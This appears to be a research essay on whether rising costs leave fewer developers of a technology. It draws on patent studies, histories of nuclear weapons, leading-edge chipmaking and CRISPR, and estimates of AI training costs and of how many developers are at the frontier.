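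They also found a trend towards stable leaders in almost every country, fastest in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Japan. One explanation is that many technologies were maturing at the same time, in which case a new technology could reverse the trend. Another is that large established firms are taking over innovation more permanently, as Schumpeter expected in 1942. Their data end in 2015, before large language models, which might help to decide between the two explanations.

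### Whether capital intensity adds anything

Neither study included capital intensity or the cost of research as a variable. Breschi and colleagues came closest in a footnoted check, which used the average value added in each industry as a sign of barriers to entering its product markets. (Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and services.) Higher value added went with the deepening pattern, but including it barely changed the estimated effects of protection and the other regime variables.

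Barriers to entry may therefore matter in addition to protection, and the effect of protection does not seem to result merely from high barriers. But this check is not a direct test of capital intensity, because a firm can have high value added through a famous brand or size alone. Breschi and colleagues also did not publish the full results of the check.

Even with a good measure of capital, the effects of capital costs and cumulative knowledge would be hard to separate. A company that builds an expensive plant learns from running it, and a rival without a plant cannot learn the same things, so high costs can make knowledge more cumulative. If researchers control for cumulativeness, they remove part of the effect of capital costs that they want to measure. Sutton's theory raises a similar difficulty, because it holds that firms choose how much to spend on research partly in response to competition.

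The patent data therefore leave open whether capital intensity predicts concentration once protection and cumulative knowledge are taken into account. They do provide a fairly good reason to ask how easily developers can keep their methods from rivals, as well as how much those methods cost, when forecasting how many developers will reach advanced AI. Even then, most of the variation between technologies remains unexplained.

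### AI patents and what patents miss

Applying these methods to AI requires deciding which patents are about AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this for US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | How it identifies AI patents | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms such as "neural network" or "robotics" in the text | 54,145 |
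| WIPO (World Intellectual Property Organization) | Keywords combined with official technology codes | 158,652 |
| Science | Citations to scientific work on AI | 178,004 |
| USPTO | A machine-learning classifier applied to text and citations | 595,047 |

Together, the four methods of identifying AI patents found about 732,000, but only 10,062 (1.37 percent) were found by all four. Under every method, invention was concentrated among a few firms, though least so in the technology areas that the keyword method picks out. The largest technology companies were most dominant in electronics and computing, while patents on applications of AI were spread across more firms. A researcher who counts more hardware as AI can therefore find more concentration than one who counts more applications.

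Montagna's master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence as a Hybrid Schumpeterian Technological Regime* (2026), found both of Schumpeter's patterns of innovation in 19,459 AI patents from 2006 to 2024. The patents came from 7,019 applicants, but a small group of leading firms accounted for a disproportionate share. Many of the smaller applicants were probably applying AI to their own products, so the number of applicants overstates the number of potential developers of frontier models.

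Patent counts also give every invention the same weight unless researchers adjust for citations or renewals. A company with a thousand minor patents on image recognition would rank far above one with a single decisive improvement in training. The second company might not appear at all, because patent applications normally become public and it may prefer to keep its training methods secret. Patents are also unlikely to contain much of what distinguishes one frontier model from another, including the weights, training data, unpublished code and experience of the engineers who ran the training. Other improvements appear in papers or open-source software and are never patented.

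These omissions could bias the measured concentration in either direction. The field will look more open than it is if the leaders rely on secrecy while smaller firms patent to impress investors, and more closed than it is if small teams publish their ideas freely while large companies patent everything they can. The omissions are also largest where secrecy works best, which is where we would expect a few stable leaders based on Breschi and colleagues' results.

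## Case histories: nuclear weapons, leading-edge chips and gene editing

Histories of single technologies can record some of the costs and failed attempts that patents and lists of discoveries leave out. Nuclear weapons began as one of the most expensive projects of their time, chip plants have been getting more expensive for decades, and a few biologists worked out CRISPR gene editing in ordinary laboratories. For each technology, we can ask how much it cost to enter the field, how many serious independent attempts there were, how many succeeded, how long the second success took, and what spread or contained the technology.

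### Nuclear weapons

By the end of 1945, the United States had spent about $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts this to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars and breaks it down by site. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84 percent of the spending, and Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, accounted for 4 percent. The managers paid for several kinds of plant at once because they did not know which production method would work in time, and anyone who already knew could have spent much less.

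Although huge for a single project, the sum was a small part of the country's war spending. Up to August 1945, it came to less than a third of what the country spent on tanks, so another great power might have paid for a similar project by spending less on other weapons.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published the result within weeks, so the basic idea was public. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* describes how scientists in the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan then tried to alert their governments, and how all five countries began small exploratory programmes. Only the American one, with British and Canadian help, grew into a full industrial effort during the war. Germany spent the equivalent of about $2 million, a thousandth of the American figure, and its work never got beyond laboratory research. By early 1942, the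 German army had concluded that fission would not decide the war, and it handed the programme to a civilian research council. Cost was part of the reason only one country made a serious wartime attempt, and so was each government's guess about whether a bomb would be ready in time to matter.

More states tried later. In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Ten of the 17 succeeded, which is a high rate for something so difficult. The chance of technical success was probably even higher, because several of the other seven stopped for political reasons.

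The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists the date of the first nuclear test by each of the eight states that have openly conducted one. The last column below is derived from those dates.

| State | First test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
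| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 |

The other two of Bleek's ten are Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal but probably built its first weapon in the 1960s, and South Africa, which built six weapons and later dismantled them. A country can also test a weapon long after it is first able to build one, as Pakistan probably did.

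The most important lag was the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, and the United States badly overestimated it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a 1949 American intelligence report that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

Soviet spies had supplied detailed information from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet device was almost a copy of the one the Americans had tested in 1945. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* estimates that this brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, so the lag would otherwise have been five years or more. A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* credits espionage with letting the Soviets avoid every American dead end, at a fraction of the cost and manpower.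 Wellerstein is more cautious. Archives opened after the Cold War show that Soviet administrators did not fully trust the stolen data and made their own scientists reproduce it, and that the main constraint was the supply of raw materials. These accounts can be reconciled, since checking a known answer is quicker than searching for one. But if ore was the main constraint, better American security would have delayed the Soviet bomb by less than the espionage accounts imply. American officials had also tried to secure the rights to all the important known uranium deposits.

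Secrecy also revealed the project's existence. In 1942, the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him that the two countries were probably working on an atomic bomb.

Open help mattered in other cases. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 at relatively low cost, even though an American law had cut off further assistance in 1946. Soviet technicians helped China until the two governments fell out. Nuclear technology also spread through the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge blueprints from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

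It is therefore hard to find a second strictly independent developer. Even a state that copied no designs knew after August 1945 that the bomb worked, which removed the doubt that had kept other governments' wartime programmes small. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)* adds that there was never a secret scientific principle to steal, because the difficulties were in the engineering. The record is good evidence that determined states could repeat an expensive project after another state had succeeded, but it is a poor guide to how many would have gone first.

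### The gas centrifuge as a change of route

Most of the cost of the first uranium bomb went into enrichment, which raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The gas centrifuge later made enrichment far cheaper. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help.

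*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's cost comparison. The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A small centrifuge plant with a few dozen staff might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Brookings puts the diffusion plant at $5.8 billion in 1996 dollars, or nearly $9 billion in 2014 dollars, so the cost of entry to enrichment fell by a factor of several hundred. The comparison somewhat overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because the Oak Ridge plant was far larger, and enrichment is only one of a weapons programme's costs. Even so, this is among the clearest historical cases of a technology moving from a capital-intensive route towards one that a small team could follow.

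Kemp based the argument on the histories of about twenty centrifuge programmes and on interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports Kemp's finding that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. In Kemp's view, technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. States still need the ability to run a research programme, which Libya, and perhaps Iraq, lacked.

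By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges with their own industries and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Both claims may be true. Many of the states that developed centrifuges on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and never built a bomb, whereas those that most wanted a bomb often had weaker industries and needed suppliers. If so, the average country's ability to build centrifuges is a poor guide to how much export controls delay the countries that cause concern.

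Seven states had nuclear weapons by the end of 1974. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since, and South Africa has given its weapons up. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states. If cost had been what kept the number low, it should have risen sharply.

Informed people had expected many more nuclear states. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a list of eight that might get them by 1973, and had suggested that costs might later fall by a factor of two to five, allowing many others to build them. Of the eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The forecasters were roughly right about the technology,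 and even underestimated how far one of its costs would fall, but they assumed that a country able to build a bomb would want one.

Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk and wrote the Asterisk essay, attributes the low number mainly to governments deciding that the bomb was not worth it. American and Soviet security guarantees made the bomb less useful to allies. Inspections and export controls made it slower and more expensive to build, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made the attempt riskier. Robichaud thinks the most important influence may have been a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped to spread. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts only nine countries known or suspected to have worked secretly towards a weapon after joining the treaty. All but Iraq and Syria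 gave up well short of getting one or were persuaded to.

Kemp agrees with much of this. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that most capable countries stopped short of building a weapon because they valued their economic and security ties more. He and Robichaud still disagree about how much the controls on technology contributed. Robichaud includes them among the causes, while Kemp thinks they mostly hinder badly run programmes and those that want high-performance machines. It is hard to tell from history which view is right, because after India's 1974 test governments tightened export controls and renewed security guarantees in the same years, while centrifuge technology was spreading.

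The answer also depends on what one counts. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some latent ability to build a bomb, far more than the nine that have done so. Warheads are more concentrated than the number of nuclear-armed countries suggests. SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of usable warheads. If they hold roughly equal shares, the HHI is around 3,500, equivalent to about three equal powers.

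Political restraint can weaken too. In 2025 several European states told their allies that they wanted nuclear arrangements with France and Britain in addition to those with the United States, and in May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. If many more states decided to build weapons, cheap enrichment would start to matter in the way McNamara expected.

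### Leading-edge chips

Chipmaking, by contrast, has become increasingly expensive. Manufacturers name each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm), which once measured a feature on the chip but is now mainly a label. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In the mid-1990s, a plant for the newest generation cost somewhat over $1 billion. Such a plant now costs about $20 billion or more, and a company needs several. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, invested about $41 billion in 2025, a third of its revenue. As of January 2026, it planned to invest $52–56 billion that year.

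More than twenty companies made chips at 130 nm, the leading generation in about 2001. They dropped out one or a few at a time, mostly by deciding not to develop the next generation rather than by going bankrupt. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own advanced processes and rely on contract manufacturers. AMD spun off its plants in 2009 as GlobalFoundries. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its unprofitable chip business. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge.

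Sutton's theory describes this kind of industry, in which a growing market leads to more spending instead of more firms. But size alone didn't protect the leaders. Intel had led the industry for decades, but its 10 nm process, planned for about 2016, did not reach large volumes until 2019. By then TSMC was already selling chips of similar density. Intel had spent heavily throughout, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay. It takes years of production to learn how to get billions of transistors to work on nearly every chip, and a company can fall behind by choosing the wrong technique.

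By their own labels, TSMC, Samsung and Intel now have similar manufacturing technology. All three began producing 2 nm-class chips, or Intel's equivalent, in the second half of 2025. Their sales differ much more. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 70 percent in mid-2025 and Samsung's at about 7 percent, which gives an HHI of about 5,000, the same as a market split equally between two firms. These figures include older generations of chips and exclude chips that Intel makes for itself.

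Governments have begun to pay for entry into leading-edge chipmaking where private investors would not. Eight companies founded Japan's Rapidus in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion, about 0.15 percent of the roughly ¥5 trillion (over $30 billion) it expected to need to reach mass production. The Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025. Rapidus is working from IBM's 2 nm technology, made its first test transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, it will be a fast follower using licensed technology. In August 2025, the American government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, largely by converting grants it had already promised.

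China's SMIC is a more informative case, because American export controls have kept it from buying the best equipment. It was making 7 nm chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC, and late in 2025 analysts found a chip from a newer SMIC process that came close to the 5 nm generation TSMC had sold since 2020. SMIC uses older machines that must print some layers in several passes, which raises costs and lowers the share of chips that work. A company with state support can evidently get within about five years of the leading edge this way, though probably not at a price that would attract customers who could buy elsewhere.

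SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML supplies. A standard machine costs around $200 million and the newest type nearly twice that. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on research over 17 years before the technology was ready, and its suppliers spent more. In 2012, three rival chipmakers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought 23 percent of ASML between them and contributed about €1.4 billion to its research. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had competed with ASML in earlier kinds of lithography but dropped out of EUV. Nikon had failed to get the access to American government research on EUV that ASML received in the late 1990s.

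The €6 billion entry cost for making EUV machines is much less than the price of one leading-edge plant. Yet three companies own such plants and only ASML makes the machines, so the most concentrated stage is not the one with the highest entry cost. A newcomer to EUV lacks the accumulated experience of ASML and hundreds of specialised suppliers, and customers willing to wait ten years or more. Even a government may find these hard to buy. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

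Other stages are also concentrated. Akimitsu finds that three companies hold 74 percent of the market for chip-design software and five supply 90 percent of silicon wafers. In the same data, Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge logic manufacturing, but that figure comes from 2021 research, before TSMC began production in Arizona. Akimitsu also explains why a monopoly over a minor input can matter. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost raises that cost by only about 1 percent, but a chipmaker that cannot get the input cannot make the chip. SMIC's problem with EUV is lack of access, and the power to deny access is why governments treat chips as a point of control over AI.

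### CRISPR gene editing

CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses. One of its enzymes, Cas9, cuts DNA at a place that matches a short strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. By replacing that strand, researchers can cut almost any gene they choose. Earlier editing methods needed a new protein for each target, which commonly cost $5,000 or more to order. In 2015, the journalist Heidi Ledford reported in *Nature* that the materials for a CRISPR experiment could cost as little as $30. Developing the method cost more, but still required only the work of a few researchers in ordinary, well-equipped laboratories.

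At least two groups independently found the CRISPR method of gene editing. Jennifer Doudna at Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published their demonstration on purified DNA in *Science* on 28 June 2012. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius had submitted a similar result first, to *Cell* in April, but the editors rejected it without review. It appeared elsewhere in September, less than ten weeks after the *Science* paper. Doudna and Charpentier won the Nobel Prize for the method in 2020.

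Four groups then made CRISPR work in human cells. Feng Zhang's group at the Broad Institute and George Church's at Harvard both published on 3 January 2013, and Doudna's group and Jin-Soo Kim's in Seoul followed before the end of the month. These four results are less clearly independent. Zhang had been working on CRISPR since 2011, but all four groups submitted their papers after the June 2012 publication, and Zhang and Church both tested a version of the guide molecule it described. The results may have come close together partly because several teams had read the same paper. The number of other groups that tried and gave up is unknown.

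The method then spread faster than nuclear weapons or advanced chips. Laboratories deposited CRISPR DNA with Addgene, a non-profit repository that mails samples to researchers for a small fee. By early 2018, it had sent more than 100,000 CRISPR samples to about 3,400 laboratories. There were also almost no technical barriers to misuse. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment, so law and professional opinion are mainly what restrain others.

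Several groups have claimed the commercial rights. Berkeley, the University of Vienna and Charpentier applied for a patent in May 2012, and the Broad Institute applied in December. The Broad paid for faster examination and received the first American patent in April 2014. Because both applications predated March 2013, the old first-to-invent rule applied and the patent office held interference proceedings. Its judges ruled in 2017 that the two sides' claims were different enough to stand separately, and in 2022 that the Broad was first to make the method work in cells with a nucleus, which include human cells. In May 2025, an appeals court sent part of the 2022 ruling back because the judges had used the wrong test for when the Berkeley side had conceived the invention. Kim's company ToolGen and the supplier Sigma-Aldrich also have rival claims.

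Meanwhile, the two sides let academics use the method for research but granted broad exclusive licences for human medicine to companies that their scientists had helped found. The Broad's rights went to Editas Medicine, Berkeley's reached Intellia Therapeutics through another start-up, and Charpentier's went to CRISPR Therapeutics. The legal scholars Jorge Contreras and Jacob Sherkow called this arrangement surrogate licensing and warned in 2017 that no three companies could develop treatments for all the roughly 20,000 human genes their licences covered. However, the Broad lets others apply for licences to target genes that Editas is not pursuing.

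Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, shows how much these rights are worth. American regulators approved it for sickle-cell disease in December 2023. Vertex had developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics, which already held Charpentier's rights. Within days of the approval, Vertex agreed to pay Editas $50 million upfront, plus later fees, for a licence to the Broad's patents. Although the technique costs $30 to try, selling a treatment based on it without legal risk required permission from both sides of a patent dispute. Even without patents, few of the 3,400 laboratories could have brought a treatment to market, because tests on patients and a specialised factory cost far more than the discovery.

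### Where the cases break the simple prediction

Chip plants fit the usual assumption that higher costs leave fewer developers, since the number of companies fell from more than twenty to three as costs rose. The other evidence fits much less well. The bomb was expensive, but the United States did not remain the only nuclear state for long, because a rival state was afraid enough to pay for its own. When one of the bomb's largest costs then collapsed, the number of nuclear states barely grew, because most governments did not want a bomb or feared what would happen if they tried to build one. ASML has a monopoly on a technology that cost less to develop than its customers' factories cost to build. CRISPR was cheap and had several discoverers, as the assumption would suggest, but three start-ups ended up with most of the rights to use it in medicine.

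Cost seems to predict the lag better, which was weeks for CRISPR and years for the bomb and for SMIC's chips. But biologists published their results at once, while governments kept the bomb secret and chipmakers guard their processes. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of cost. If a cheap method were kept secret, as GCHQ kept its encryption method, a second team might take just as long to publish it.

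The three cases are also not a fair sample. All are famous technologies that succeeded, and their costs are near the extremes. They refute the claim that expensive technologies always end up with one developer and cheap ones with many, but three chosen cases can't establish another rule. In particular, the restraint that kept Sweden and Japan from building a bomb may be a poor guide to AI, because companies can sell AI to almost everyone.

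| | Nuclear weapons | Leading-edge chips | CRISPR gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | $1.89 billion by the end of 1945; enrichment later became far cheaper | About $20 billion or more per plant | An ordinary laboratory to discover; from $30 in materials to use |
| Serious independent attempts | One during the war; 17 national programmes in all, most with some outside knowledge | More than 20 companies in about 2001; five now, including Rapidus and SMIC | At least two for the basic method; failed attempts unknown |
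| Successes | Ten states, of which nine still have weapons | Three companies at the front, with SMIC behind; one EUV supplier | Two groups on purified DNA; four in human cells by January 2013 |
| Lag | 4.1 years to the second state | Months among the top three; four to five years for SMIC | Under ten weeks in print |
| What spread it | Spies, allies, Khan's network and proof that it worked | Licences and state money | Open publication and cheap samples by post |
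| What contained it | Security guarantees, treaties, threats and scarce materials | Plant costs, production experience and export controls | Patents and the cost of drug trials; laws on embryo editing |

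## How many developers are at the AI frontier, and what entry costs

Training a leading AI model gets several times more expensive every year or two. As chipmaking grew more expensive, fewer companies stayed at the frontier, but so far the number of companies training very large AI models has risen sharply since 2023. Whether this contradicts the usual assumption that rising costs leave fewer developers depends on which costs and companies one counts.

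### What a training run costs

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of up to 45 models in three ways. The first adds the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' value used up in training. The second prices the computing at cloud rental rates, and the third includes research staff's pay. The paper found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

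Most of these researchers work at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI development. Its *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of cost growth, 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The institute also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has recently bought 49 percent more performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which is consistent with the 3.5-fold figure. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the cost by 80, and the 3.5-fold rate multiplies it by 525.

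The leading training run cost around $500 million in 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected a cost of $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates about $1.5 billion for 2026 and $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if the current memory chip shortage lasts. The $18 billion forecast assumes that compute per run grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate since 2020, and that each operation gets 25 percent cheaper every year. Forecasts for 2030 depend more on the assumed slowdown than on present costs. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the same calculation would give nearly $300 billion.

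All these figures include the cost of the machines only for the time a run uses them. Abecassis and colleagues project that the $1.1 billion run in 2026 will use a cluster of chips that costs $5.7 billion. A newcomer must buy the whole cluster or find someone willing to rent it out.

### What the training figure leaves out

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers run many experiments to find out which methods work at scale, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI found that final runs took only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The share varied among the three, probably because a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed.

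Whole budgets give a better idea of what it costs to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

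Some of this pays for answering customers' questions, which is a running cost rather than a cost of entry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between answering customers and research. If the split has not changed, OpenAI's research compute will cost about $25 billion in 2026, roughly 17 to 23 times the estimates for a single leading training run, so a rival would need to budget for far more than the training run.

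But not all of the $25 billion is sunk. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, though often under multi-year contracts. Companies that own their hardware can rent it out. In 2026, xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. A developer that falls behind can evidently recover much of what it paid for chips, at least while chips are scarce, but not what it spent on salaries and failed experiments.

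### Counting developers by compute

One way to count developers is to pick an amount of training compute and see who has used it. OpenAI was the first to pass 10^25 FLOP, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Google and Inflection AI announced models of that size before the end of the year, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 of them. They came from 12 developers:

- OpenAI, with eight models, Google with six and Anthropic with five;
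- xAI, Meta, Inflection, the French company Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), with two each;
- Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, with one each.

The list is approximate. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models are just above the compute threshold, and another 22 models might belong on the list. Inflection is included although Microsoft had effectively taken over its team in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing because they built competitive models with less compute.

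Much less is known about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass that level, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had probably passed it by the middle of the year. If the trend continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No complete count exists for late 2026 because the leading developers now disclose so little. The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and there may well have been larger ones since.

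A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass every year. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP now costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which many companies can afford even if they could never match OpenAI's budget. Fewer developers pass a threshold that rises with the compute of the largest model. In mid-2025, only five of the 12 developers had a model with at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose model was still in training. At the end of 2023, at least three developers had a model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at that time. These numbers are too rough to establish a trend, but they don't suggest a collapse in the number of developers near the frontier.

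The same five had the most computing power at the end of 2025. The estimates below are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
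| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The amount of compute a developer has matches the quality of its models only roughly. In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, with nearly as much compute as Anthropic a year earlier, is spending heavily to catch up. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese developers as part of the frontier in principle, because their models are globally competitive, but does not yet have figures for them.

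### Why the concentration indices disagree

Akimitsu's indices of about 490 for developers, 1,410 for cloud companies and 5,539 for countries differ partly because combining actors into larger groups can only raise the index. For example, an industry of twenty equal developers scores 500. If ten are American and ten are Chinese, it scores 5,000 by country, even though each developer's market share is the same.

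The cloud figure is higher than the developer figure because three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. It measures revenue from all kinds of cloud infrastructure, so it only roughly indicates who rents out AI chips.

A more serious problem with the developer figure is that Akimitsu takes the models from Epoch AI's database without defining "frontier". The sample has 168 models for 2024 and 164 for 2025. Epoch AI reserves "frontier" for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and it found that only about two models a month passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Most of Akimitsu's models must therefore be much smaller than the leaders. The sample looks more like the list in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which covers models above 10^23 FLOP. That list had 32 models by 2022, and Akimitsu counts 30 for that year. If this is the source, a model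 could qualify with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

The shorter list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP allows a check. Every row below without Akimitsu's name is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Sample | Unit counted | HHI | Equal-sized actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu: 164 releases in 2025 | Developers | about 490 | 20 |
| 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | Developers | 1,370 | 7.3 |
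| Compute used by the five developers above | Developers | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Akimitsu: 164 releases in 2025 | Countries | about 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Akimitsu: 23 releases, January to July 2026 | Countries | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | Countries | 6,400 | 1.6 |

The number of equal-sized developers falls from 20 in Akimitsu's sample to about seven when the threshold is raised to models of GPT-4's size. Both counts give large and small models the same weight. The compute row accounts for size but includes only the top five developers, so its figure of 4.5 is too low for the industry as a whole.

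Akimitsu's country index appears to have jumped in 2026, but the evidence is slight. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48 percent) and American organisations released 68 (41 percent), which implies an index of only about 4,000. The 2026 figure of 5,539, which Akimitsu calls provisional, is based on 23 models. It exactly matches a split of 16, six and one between three countries, and two more releases from the second-placed country would lower it to about 5,100.

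A different country leads in each of the two samples. China had the most releases in 2025, but Chinese developers account for only four of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and American developers for 26. The leader also depends on how use is measured. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest, so they are probably not typical of the customers who pay most for AI.

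### Who has the computing power

Computing power is at least as concentrated by country as models are. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of nearly 5,900, equivalent to 1.7 countries with equal shares. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, likewise attribute about 90 percent of the capacity behind frontier systems to two countries.

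These shares come from a survey that covers less than a tenth of the world's chips. Abecassis and colleagues' chart of the survey data shows 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China, whereas chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. The shares would be wrong if the survey missed a larger fraction of one country's chips than of the other's.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. But the companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI chips. The rest ran smaller developers'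 models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and other workloads. Google's cloud business takes about half of the company's machine-learning compute, and some of that goes to outside customers, including developers that compete with Google DeepMind.

### Why the number has not collapsed

Many people expected rising costs to drive out all but the richest companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier training would need by 2030, and that regulators could therefore concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies and their partners. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began as start-ups, are among the leaders, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. But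 both rely on hardware owned by much larger companies, so Belfield has been more accurate about the biggest companies and their partners than about start-ups.

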